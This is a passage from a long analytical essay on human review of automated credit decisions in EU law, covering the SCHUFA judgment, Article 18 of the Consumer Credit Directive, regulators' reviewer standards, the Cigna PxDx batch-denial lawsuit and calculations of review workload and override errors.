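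A lender therefore stays outside Article 22 if a person has a real part in each decision. Otherwise it needs an exception and has to offer human intervention afterwards. This gives lenders an incentive to involve a person in name only. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) write in *Crediting Humans* that Article 22 has led companies to include people pro forma in increasingly automated processes.

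### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy consumers are. To calculate a score, it assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

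In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

The Wiesbaden judges were worried about a gap in protection that would leave OQ with a right to an explanation of her score but no way to get it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing. The lender might have to explain it but couldn't, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

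### The court's reasoning

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The court interpreted the word broadly, partly because the introduction to the law says that a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness can be a decision.

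The automation condition was then easy to meet because the court applied it to SCHUFA's calculation, which was automated, and not to the lender's refusal. A bank employee who looked at the file later could not change how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The condition about effects was harder to establish, since a score is not itself a refusal of a loan. The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role" and affected the consumer significantly.

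The court also reasoned that if producing a score were only preparation for someone else's decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between an agency and a lender. Its broader reading closes this gap, which the Wiesbaden judges had described.

On 7 December 2023 the court therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it automatically produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. According to Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 then fall on the agency as well as the lender.

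SCHUFA's scores could still be lawful after the judgment under one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court considered a German law on credit scoring as a possible basis for an exception, but doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates how companies use a score, not how agencies produce one. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

For a customer like OQ, the right to information is probably worth more than the right to human intervention by the agency. An employee at the agency can correct a false entry but can't grant a loan, so if the plasterer explained her broken wrist to the agency, the explanation might never reach anyone who could act on it. Züger and colleagues cite a later judgment on the right to information, C-203/22, in which the Court of Justice held that companies must describe the procedure they actually applied. The person must be able to understand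 from the description which of her data the company used, and how.

### Three lenders

Suppose three lenders buy the same score from an agency. Each receives 1,000 applications, 250 of them from people whose score is below the lender's minimum. The first lender always follows the score. The second automatically refuses 150 of the 250 and has employees review the 100 just below the minimum. At the third, an officer talks to every applicant and looks for facts the score leaves out.

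| Lender's practice | Applicants with a low score | Refused | Is the score itself a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the score | 250 | 250 (100%) | Yes |
| Reviews borderline cases: far below the minimum | 150 | 150 (100%) | Very probably |
| Reviews borderline cases: just below the minimum | 100 | 60 (60%) | Probably not |
| Gathers new facts on everyone | 250 | 175 (70%) | Probably not |

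When a lender always follows the score, the score clearly counts as the decision. This would be true even if an employee signed every refusal, because the court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, not who signed. The same probably applies to the German banks that reportedly stop advising a customer after checking her credit score, at least for the customers they turn away.

The lender that reviews borderline cases is harder to classify. It refuses 210 of the 250 people with low scores, or 84 percent, and the court didn't say whether that counts as "almost all". It makes more sense to consider borderline applicants separately from those far below the minimum, because the holding refers to the lender's contract "with that person", and someone far below the minimum gains nothing from a review that only other applicants get. But the case didn't involve a lender of this kind,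 so another court could see it differently.

The lender that gathers new facts treats the score as one piece of evidence among several, and it still lends to 75 people with low scores. The case would be less clear if its officers refused 240 of the 250, because they might be following the score or the score might be accurate.

The lender could find out how strongly its officers draw on the score by having them judge a sample of applications before and after they see it. If they refuse almost the same people both times, the score isn't determining the outcome. If they refuse many applicants they had approved before seeing the score, they are drawing on it strongly. Written reasons, like those the loan officers in Zhejiang had to give, would also help the lender show what its officers had considered.

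The plasterer's case is different again because her bank calculates its own score, and the judgment doesn't settle it. The bank has the information she would need, so there is no gap between two companies. The question is whether the bank's refusal is itself solely automated. Züger and colleagues think the judgment answers this too. On their reading, a decision remains solely automated if the person who makes it draws strongly on the system's output.

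That goes further than the holding, which concerns only the agency's score. The court mentioned the possibility that Article 22 also covers the lender's own decision but did not rule on it. There is a good argument for the wider reading, because without it a bank could escape Article 22 by calculating the score itself and having an employee sign the refusals. Regulators have their own tests for whether such an employee takes a real part in the decision.

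### The missing threshold

Lenders and agencies can fairly object that "draws strongly" is too vague. "Determining role" and "almost all cases" don't help much, since none of these phrases sets a numerical threshold. A lender whose employees approve one in ten applicants with low scores can't tell whether the score counts as the decision.

The agency has a bigger problem because it sells the same score to all three lenders. The same calculation can therefore be an automated decision for one client and only information for another. The agency may not know how its clients use the score, and they can change how they use it without telling the agency.

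The best reply is that a national court has to establish as a fact how strongly a lender relies on a score, using evidence about that lender. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and doesn't decide the dispute itself. The word "strongly" was already in the Wiesbaden court's question, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks.

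A fixed number would also be easy to get around. If the limit were 95 percent agreement, a bank could stay under it by approving slightly more than one in 20 low-scoring applicants at random, without reviewing any applications. A judge can detect this by asking whether the score really determined the refusals.

This explains why the court gave no number but doesn't help a lender that has to design a process now. The cautious course is to assume that Article 22 applies and provide the safeguards. The lender and the agency would each still need an exception for their own automated decisions. An agency can at least ask its clients how they use its scores and limit that use in its contracts.

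### Who can change the outcome inside a lender

How strongly a lender relies on a score depends on what its employees may do when they disagree with it. Züger and colleagues studied this for German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The other nine came from organisations such as debt advice services, SCHUFA and BaFin, the German financial regulator. They used the answers to map the lending process and identify what influences the people in it.

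In the process they describe, the bank's system combines an agency's score with the bank's own data, such as income and account history, and then shows a traffic light. Green means the adviser at the front desk should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the system can't give a clear answer, so a risk analyst has to examine the application. This resembles the process at the invented lender that reviews borderline cases.

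Front-desk advisers influence the outcome mainly through what they enter. They can ask the customer questions and correct mistakes before the system calculates anything, and they can start a manual process when a case doesn't fit the form. One banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that went through because an employee understood their situation and did everything by hand.

Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment was easily enough to cover the gap, but the system classified him as a customer without income. Züger and colleagues propose calling the employee's role in such cases the "special case handling role". The plasterer would need someone in this role, but her bank's system might not indicate that her case was special.

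Risk analysts have more freedom to use additional criteria and decide largely independently of the system. According to one credit risk expert, an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. This doesn't always help the customer. An adviser to business customers said that colleagues sometimes turn down a sound company because another borrower in the same industry once defaulted.

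Other people affect the outcome without seeing the application. Managers set the rules behind the traffic light, and IT staff build them into the system. The agency provides a score, which it calculates from data supplied by others, such as mobile phone companies. If one of those entries is wrong, correcting it at the agency could turn a red light yellow, but the bank's adviser may not know the entry exists.

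Züger and colleagues list seven factors that influence advisers and analysts directly:

| Factor | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Contact with the customer | Advisers can notice errors and unusual circumstances |
| Freedom to decide | An analyst may assess the case afresh or start from the recommendation |
| Understanding of the system | Staff who know its limits can tell when to challenge it |
| Incentives | Rewards for lending more encourage risk, and rewards for accuracy encourage caution |
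| Treatment of errors | Fear of punishment can discourage staff from departing from the recommendation |
| Experience | It speeds up decisions but can turn into unthinking routine |
| View of their own profession | Some trust human expertise more, others the "objective" system |

They add seven technical factors, including the quality of the data, the design of the input form and the system's ability to pass doubtful cases to a person. Outside pressures, such as a shortage of skilled staff, also matter.

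Staff often misunderstood the system. Even employees who worked closely with it called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. An adviser who thinks the system has learned from thousands of similar customers may hesitate to contradict a red light, even if it was caused by a simple income rule that makes no sense for the man with the severance payment.

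The study describes who may change a decision but not how often anyone does, or whether the changes improve decisions. More than half of the interviewees worked for lenders, which have an interest in presenting their decisions as human ones. The credit risk expert insisted that people make the decisions, but the Wiesbaden court found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

Both may be right. Analysts can exercise real judgment on the yellow cases while most customers with a low agency score get a red light and never reach an analyst. Banks may also differ, since one that has handled a customer's salary for ten years needs an agency's score less than one that has never dealt with her. To settle the matter, a court would need to know how often customers with low scores got a loan, and the interviews don't provide that information.

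### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The article would have set out the conditions under which automated decisions are lawful, instead of a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

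The Commission also wanted to clarify the exception that lets a lender automate a decision when this is necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, the exception could apply even if an employee was able to make the decision. Without that clarification, a critic can argue that automation is never necessary in such cases.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped part of this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. The clarification about contracts was still in the introductory part of a May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), which also went back to describing the protection as a right. The introductory part of an EU law guides courts in interpreting the law but doesn't create rules.

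Under the clarification, a lender that always follows the score could rely on the contract exception without showing that no employee could make the decision, though it would still have to offer human intervention. Customers would depend more on review after the decision, which would not help the laboratory assistant.

None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but doesn't mention Article 22. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had no position then and had more than 1,000 amendments to deal with.

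In June, two of Parliament's committees published a joint draft that largely kept an earlier version's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that, so Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply unchanged.

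## The right to have a credit decision reviewed by a person

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) requires EU countries to give consumers a right to human intervention that doesn't depend on Article 22 of the GDPR. This requirement has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, she can ask for a person to intervene. She can then get an explanation of the assessment, give her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

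The explanation must be clear and must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. According to the directive's introduction, in the text agreed by the Council of the EU and the European Parliament, it should also include the main variables. A lender can correct the assessment without changing the decision. Under the introduction, a review need not lead to a loan, and a lender may still refuse someone whose assessment is good.

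A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and explain how she can get a human assessment and contest the refusal. The right to human review in Article 18 also covers approved applications. The laboratory assistant who got her kitchen loan could ask how the bank had assessed her income, and might learn that it expected her salary to continue for four years. If the bank later discovers that its assessment was faulty, it can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms for that reason, since she didn't knowingly withhold anything.

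A bank may want its conversational assistant to handle these requests. The assistant could draft the explanation and collect the customer's objections. However, the directive defines human intervention as the explanation, the customer's statement and the review, so an assistant that handled all three alone would probably not satisfy the directive.

### "Involves" and "solely"

Because Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, a refused customer may have to argue over whether the employee who signed the refusal had a real part in it, which is hard to know from outside the bank. Article 18 of the directive, however, applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing.

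| How the lender refuses a consumer | Does Article 22 of the GDPR cover the refusal? | Does Article 18 of the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses without an employee | Yes | Yes |
| An employee signs every recommendation without reading the file | Probably, but the bank may dispute it | Yes |
| An officer interviews the applicant and treats the score as one fact among several | Probably not | Yes |
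| An officer works only from paper documents | No | No |

In data protection law, even storing or consulting personal data counts as processing, so few lenders today would fit the last row. A lender could argue for a narrower reading, because the directive's introduction justifies the right by the high stakes of AI credit scoring. On that reading, a customer would not have the right if an officer looked up one database entry and did the rest by hand. The article contains no such limit, but the right is too new for the courts to have settled the question.

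Article 22 gives lenders an incentive to have someone sign the AI's recommendations. Article 18's wider wording removes that incentive, because a lender can't avoid Article 18 this way. But Article 18 is weaker in that it prohibits nothing, so a lender with an exception under Article 22 may continue to refuse applicants with low scores automatically.

The wider wording also means that an employee may review her own refusal, because the directive doesn't require a different reviewer. She would then have a reason to defend it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the paper that described the Polish job centres, discusses having two people judge critical decisions. In one version, neither knows the other's conclusion, so the first judgment doesn't influence the second. A bank's reviewer will know that the loan was refused, because that is usually why the customer is asking, but the bank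 can withhold the score and the first employee's notes until the reviewer has formed a view.

### Loans and countries outside the right

The directive excludes loans secured on a home and loans for buying one, which have had their own EU directive since 2014, and most other loans above €100,000. A family refused a mortgage can still use Article 22 if the refusal was solely automated, but they can't use the broader right in Article 18 for what is often the largest loan of their lives. The directive also excludes business loans, so the plasterer can't invoke Article 18 for her van loan.

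The right extends to many small purchases. In Austria, the new law covers loans under €200 and many interest-free instalment plans, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement from the Handelsverband, the country's retail association. If a company like Klarna refuses a shopper an instalment plan for a €90 jacket, the shopper could therefore ask for a person to review the refusal. The retailers argue that the cost of credit checks should be proportionate to such small amounts. The same argument applies to reviews, since half an hour of an employee's time could easily cost more than the lender would earn from the plan.

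Many EU countries missed the 20 November 2025 deadline to pass the laws the directive requires. In January 2026 the European Commission sent formal letters to 23 of the 27 because they had not reported passing them. On 1 October, 16 still hadn't reported complete laws, including France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Ireland, and the Commission gave them two more months, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). Some of the 16 may have passed part of the required laws. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that the new guarantees for borrowers were not in force in Spain in early October.

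This delay matters because a directive generally binds governments, not private companies. If a country hasn't written Article 18 into national law, a customer usually can't invoke it against her bank. She can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or claim compensation from the state, but neither is practical for someone who needs a loan this month.

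Germany passed its law in April 2026 and rewrote its rules on credit scores at the same time. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) contains a new section 37a of the data protection act, in force since 20 November. The section replaces the provision that the Wiesbaden judges had doubted in the SCHUFA case. Because it covers producing scores as well as using them, it may give agencies the exception from Article 22 that they need. In return, a person can contest a decision that rests on a score, state her view, and have "a natural person" decide. Anyone who produces scores must also tell her on request which of her data went into the score, how much weight the most influential criteria had, how meaningful the score is, and who received it.

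### A refused loan for a new heating system

Suppose the plasterer, who lives in Germany, also wants €12,000 for a private purchase, replacing the heating in her home. She applies for an unsecured loan over five years at 7 percent interest. The bank's model again estimates a 9 percent risk of default. The limit is still 6 percent, so the bank refuses, and she asks for human intervention.

The bank first has to explain its assessment, because a letter that mentions only a low score would not give her enough to respond to. In its draft guidance for the UK, the ICO says a loan customer may need to know which data the system processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The period matters here. If the bank explains that it used her income for the last calendar year, which was €24,000 after tax, she can see the problem, which is that she earned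 €3,000 a month for only eight months of that year.

She can now add facts, but the most obvious one, her broken wrist, is health data. Information for the assessment must not include health data, and Article 18 has no exception for a customer who volunteers it. It is safer to prove the financial facts without the diagnosis. Her invoices and bank statements can show that her income stopped for four months, returned to €3,000, and has stayed there for the past six months. The reviewer can conclude that the drop in income was temporary without knowing what caused it.

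| Per month | Bank's first assessment | With the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Income after tax | €2,000 | €3,000 |
| Living costs | €1,850 | €1,850 |
| Left before the loan | €150 | €1,150 |
| Instalment | €238 | €238 |
| Left after the loan | –€88 | €912 |

German law now bars lenders from using scores calculated from payments into and out of bank accounts. The ban applies to how the score is calculated, so a human reviewer can apparently still read bank statements that the customer sends, and may be able to consider evidence excluded from the score.

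Lenders will need to get some soft information in writing. One of the loan officers in Zhejiang relied on a son's willingness to help repay his parent's loan. The directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information and to verify it appropriately, using independent documents where necessary, so a European reviewer would probably ask the son for a written guarantee.

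The reviewer should be able to correct the income and run the model again. If the model accepts only last year's total and still produces 9 percent, the reviewer must be able to depart from that result, or the plasterer's evidence can't affect the decision. The reviewer could also offer a smaller loan. The lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations, so sympathy alone isn't enough to approve the loan. But a 9 percent risk of default means a 91 percent chance that she will repay. The 6 percent limit is the bank's own policy, and the bank can allow its reviewers to make exceptions.

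In a nominal review, an employee would open the file, run the same calculation with the same €24,000, and write that the bank had carefully considered the application. The plasterer would get the same letter whether she sent ten years of accounts or nothing. The only way she can tell for herself whether the review was more than nominal is to check whether the reply mentions her new evidence, since a reviewer who has read the invoices can explain why they weren't enough.

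Article 18 sets no deadline for the review, and even a month is a long wait for an applicant without heating. In the UK, according to the ICO, a company must act on such a request within a month and may take two more months if the request is complex.

### What regulators ask of the reviewer

Unlike the directive, other rules and guidance describe the person who carries out the review, though they differ in what they cover and whether lenders have to follow them.

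The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data, if the company provides safeguards such as human intervention. The 31 March 2026 version of the ICO's guidance on these safeguards is a draft, so the details may change. The ICO wants reviewers to see the original facts behind the decision, not just an AI-written summary. Companies should also record how the person reviewed each case and track the results. If reviewers regularly change decisions after customers challenge them, the system may be faulty. Spot checks are no substitute for this right, because the customer must be able to start the review.

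The ICO's general guidance on AI adds two ways to check the reviewers. Companies can log how often and why reviewers accept or reject the AI's output. They can also give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree with the AI when they should.

The EDPS sets a higher standard in one respect, because it defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The bankers at the German savings bank would have failed this standard, since they changed many of the AI's recommendations without making the advice measurably more accurate. The standard is also hard to meet in a single customer's review, because a reviewer who rightly confirms a refusal doesn't improve that decision. It makes more sense when applied to a whole set of reviews.

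The EDPS also proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and design the oversight accordingly, for example by having reviewers judge the case before they see the system's answer. The EDPS warns that explanations don't always protect reviewers. In a 2021 experiment it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with a model's help, and their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Wang and colleagues found that loan evaluators, by contrast, used the AI's reasons to find its errors. The difference may be that simple, plausible reasons reassure people, while reasons that visibly conflict with the file make them suspicious. The EDPS's paper is advice and doesn't bind banks.

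Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will bind lenders indirectly, by requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include most of those that score consumers' creditworthiness. The person overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. The EU has moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank could therefore use an old scoring model for years without meeting Article 14. The article is mainly about design, so a system can comply even if the reviewer never uses the override button. A separate article requires companies using these systems to assign oversight to people with the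 necessary competence, training, authority and support.

California instead uses its definition of human involvement to determine when its rules on automated decisions apply. Its privacy agency completed the rules in 2025, and the duties for companies that use automated systems to make decisions start in January 2027. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A company falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

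This resembles the word "solely" in Article 22. A Californian lender with a competent reviewer avoids the rules, so its customers lose the protections, whereas a European customer would keep the right under Article 18. California's definition is precise enough to exclude someone who merely signs off on decisions. But it has limited importance for lending, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which applies to most ordinary bank loans.

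| Source | Information | Competence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO draft on human intervention | All relevant data and the customer's evidence | Training in the system's limits and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | Not mentioned |
| California's definition | The output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | Not mentioned |
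| Article 14 of the AI Act | Output that the person can interpret | Understands the system's limits and the danger of over-reliance | Can disregard or reverse the output | Not mentioned |
| EDPS paper | What the person needs to evaluate the decision | Expertise, and training that includes system failures | Can override without fearing the consequences | Enough for the type of decision |

Only the EDPS explicitly asks that reviewers have enough time. The other standards arguably imply it, since nobody can analyse all the relevant information in forty seconds. But a bank can produce certificates and a job description to prove that it trained its reviewers and gave them authority, and may never have to show how long they spend on a file.

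### Reviews that rarely change the outcome

Suppose the plasterer's neighbour also asks for a review. Repayments on his debts take up half his income, the model correctly recommended refusal, and a careful reviewer confirms the refusal. If most requests are like his, the bank will change few decisions, and its managers may wonder what the reviews are for.

The reasons may still help the neighbour. If he learns that an expensive overdraft was the deciding factor, he can pay it off before he applies again. If an agency has recorded a debt he never had, he can have it erased before it harms him with another lender. However, this is a weak argument for involving a person, since software could supply the same reasons more quickly.

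Letting someone speak before confirming a decision that affects his life also shows him respect. He may accept a refusal more easily from an employee who has asked about his situation and answered his objections. But the conversation is honest only if the employee is willing to change her mind. If the bank has already settled the outcome, the conversation only looks like a review, and it may persuade him to accept even a wrong refusal. The argument therefore supports reviews that rarely change an outcome, as long as they could.

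The strongest reason for involving a person may be responsibility. An employee who confirms the refusal can be asked to justify it by the customer, a manager or a court, and can't truthfully reply that the computer decided. The bank is legally responsible either way, but a named employee gives the customer someone to question. This is fair only if the employee had the power to decide otherwise. The EDPS warns against making the person who supervises a system the scapegoat for its failures, and a reviewer with forty seconds and no authority would be easy to blame.

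### How few people the right may protect

A critic can accept all of this and still object that most customers will never ask for a review. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 consumers a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 400 of those refused request a review, including 40 of the wrongly refused. Even if the reviewers correct 30 of those 40 refusals, the right has corrected only 3 percent of the wrong refusals, and the other 970 people remain without a loan they would have repaid.

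Customers who know little about finance are probably the least likely to request a review, as with asking for a person during a chat. The directive requires lenders to mention the right in every refusal, which should help, but many people won't read to the end of the letter.

A review can also help people who didn't ask for one. If 12 of the 30 corrected refusals involved temporary falls in income, the lender can add a question about them to its assistant's script. If that prevents 200 wrong refusals the next year, it does far more good than the 30 reviews did. But the lender will find such patterns only if it looks for them, and Article 18 doesn't require it to. The ICO's advice to analyse the results of reviews is therefore worth following outside the UK too.

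The lender could also make the right easier to use by having the assistant offer a review in the same chat where it delivers the refusal, and ask what the lender may have missed. This would suit customers who would never write a letter. If a fifth of refused customers accepted, the lender would have 4,000 reviews to do instead of 400. At half an hour each, they would take 2,000 hours, more than one employee's working year.

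## Reviewing every decision: batch approvals and the arithmetic of volume

An organisation that promises a human check on every decision needs either many reviewers or very fast ones. According to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, refused to pay more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

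### Cigna's batch denials

The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the illnesses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. If the diagnosis on a claim wasn't listed for that test or treatment, the system marked the claim for refusal. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, then signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

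One director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is 40 hours of work. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 10,000 hours, or 42 people each working 120 hours a month for both months.

Signing refusals in batches was fast enough to make small claims worth refusing. Having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before refusing it, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which was less than an individual review would have cost. The doctors' signatures may not have changed any single outcome, but if the law required a signature, getting one cheaply allowed Cigna to refuse claims it would otherwise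 have paid.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, as his doctor suspected. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

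Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received their care, so the system determined only who paid. A former executive, Ron Howrigon, replied that Cigna had been paying these claims before.

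### The court case so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage a judge generally assumes that the patients' account is true and asks whether it would amount to a violation, so the order doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

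The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge rejected Cigna's argument that it had kept this promise because its directors used the system. He found that if an algorithm decides and a director only "pushes the button", the director hasn't made the decision that the plans promised. California law also allows only a physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as unnecessary. The judge added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

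Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified which terms of their plans entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients also couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx, because Cigna presented evidence that the system had not handled their bills and those patients offered no evidence in reply.

Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The trial is scheduled for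 30 November 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Why a list of codes matters for lending

PxDx was a rule-based sorting system that compared two codes with a list people had written, whereas a credit model estimates risk from data. The directors still had the same problem as a loan reviewer with forty seconds per file, and a more sophisticated model would not have given them more time. They received a recommendation and a few facts, but any evidence that the recommendation was wrong would have been in a file they had no time to open.

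One advantage of simple rules is that they produce the same error every time, so a doctor who notices a bad entry in a list can have it corrected for every later patient. A credit model's errors may be scattered over thousands of files with nothing obvious in common, which makes it more tempting to have a person look at every file.

### A lender with 50,000 decisions a month

Suppose a lender's assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a month, which lead to 50,000 credit decisions. The lender wants a person to review each decision before it takes effect. After holidays, meetings and training, each reviewer has 120 hours a month to review them.

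If each review takes 30 minutes, as long as the loan officers' meetings in Zhejiang, the lender needs 25,000 hours a month, or about 208 reviewers. With fewer people, the time per decision shrinks:

| Reviewers | Time per decision | What a reviewer could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | 30 minutes | Talk to the applicant |
| 30 | 4.3 minutes | Compare the summary with one or two documents |
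| 3 | 26 seconds | Read the summary |
| 1, for 17 hours | 1.2 seconds | Sign |

With 30 reviewers, nobody has time to read the laboratory assistant's chat, which takes eight minutes, let alone call her. If the AI assistant becomes popular and applications double, half-hour reviews will require 208 more people than before, and a staff of 30 will have about two minutes per file. The review will become nominal if the lender leaves the number of reviewers unchanged, even if no one decides that it should.

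### When review creates more errors than it corrects

Time is only half of the calculation, because reviewers also change correct recommendations. Let N be the number of decisions and e the share that the AI gets wrong. The AI then makes N·e wrong recommendations and N·(1 − e) right ones. If d is the detection rate, reviewers correct N·e·d errors. If f is the wrong-override rate, they create N·(1 − e)·f new ones. The net gain in correct decisions is the difference:

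net gain = N[e·d − (1 − e)·f]

Suppose the AI is wrong in 4 percent of cases, and reviewers with about four minutes per file correct 60 percent of its errors but wrongly change 3 percent of its correct recommendations. Of the 50,000 recommendations, 2,000 are wrong and 48,000 are right. The reviewers correct 1,200 errors and introduce 1,440, so the lender ends up with 240 more wrong decisions than if it had followed the AI every time.

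A reviewer who signs off on everything has a net gain of zero, which is better than this. Signing off on everything still isn't justified, because the lender would be paying for a check that doesn't happen and telling customers that it does.

Review breaks even when the two terms are equal, which gives

f = e·d ÷ (1 − e)

With e at 4 percent and d at 60 percent, f must stay below 2.5 percent, which means more than half of the reviewers' overrides must be right. In the example, only 1,200 of the 2,640 overrides (45 percent) are right.

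Suppose the lender buys a better model that is wrong in only 1 percent of cases. If reviewers still find 60 percent of the errors, the break-even value of f falls to about 0.6 percent. Reviewers who continue to change 3 percent of correct recommendations would correct 300 errors a month and create 1,485. The better model leaves them fewer errors to find and slightly more correct recommendations to wrongly change. Even perfect reviewers could add only 500 correct decisions a month, compared with 2,000 before.

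For this reason, accuracy becomes a weaker justification for reviewing every decision as the model improves. A lender may still want a person involved for other reasons, such as having an employee who can answer for the decision.

### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts every error equally. Suppose instead that a wrong approval costs €600 and a wrong rejection €100, as in the earlier example. The AI approves 35,000 applications and rejects 15,000. Of its 2,000 errors, half are wrong approvals and half are wrong rejections. Reviewers who find 60 percent of each kind save the lender €360,000 in defaults and bring in €60,000 from good borrowers, for a total of €420,000.

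Whether this outweighs the 1,440 errors they create depends on which correct recommendations they change:

| Correct recommendations that reviewers change | New wrong rejections | New wrong approvals | Cost of new errors | Gain or loss for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals only | 1,440 | 0 | €144,000 | +€276,000 |
| 3% of approvals and 3% of refusals | 1,020 | 420 | €354,000 | +€66,000 |
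| Refusals only | 0 | 1,440 | €864,000 | –€444,000 |

A review can therefore make money even if it increases the number of errors, provided that the reviewers' mistakes are mostly the less costly kind. The general rule is to multiply the break-even value of f by the ratio of the average cost of the errors corrected to the average cost of the errors created. If reviewers err only by refusing good applicants, that ratio is 350 to 100, and f could be as high as 8.75 percent.

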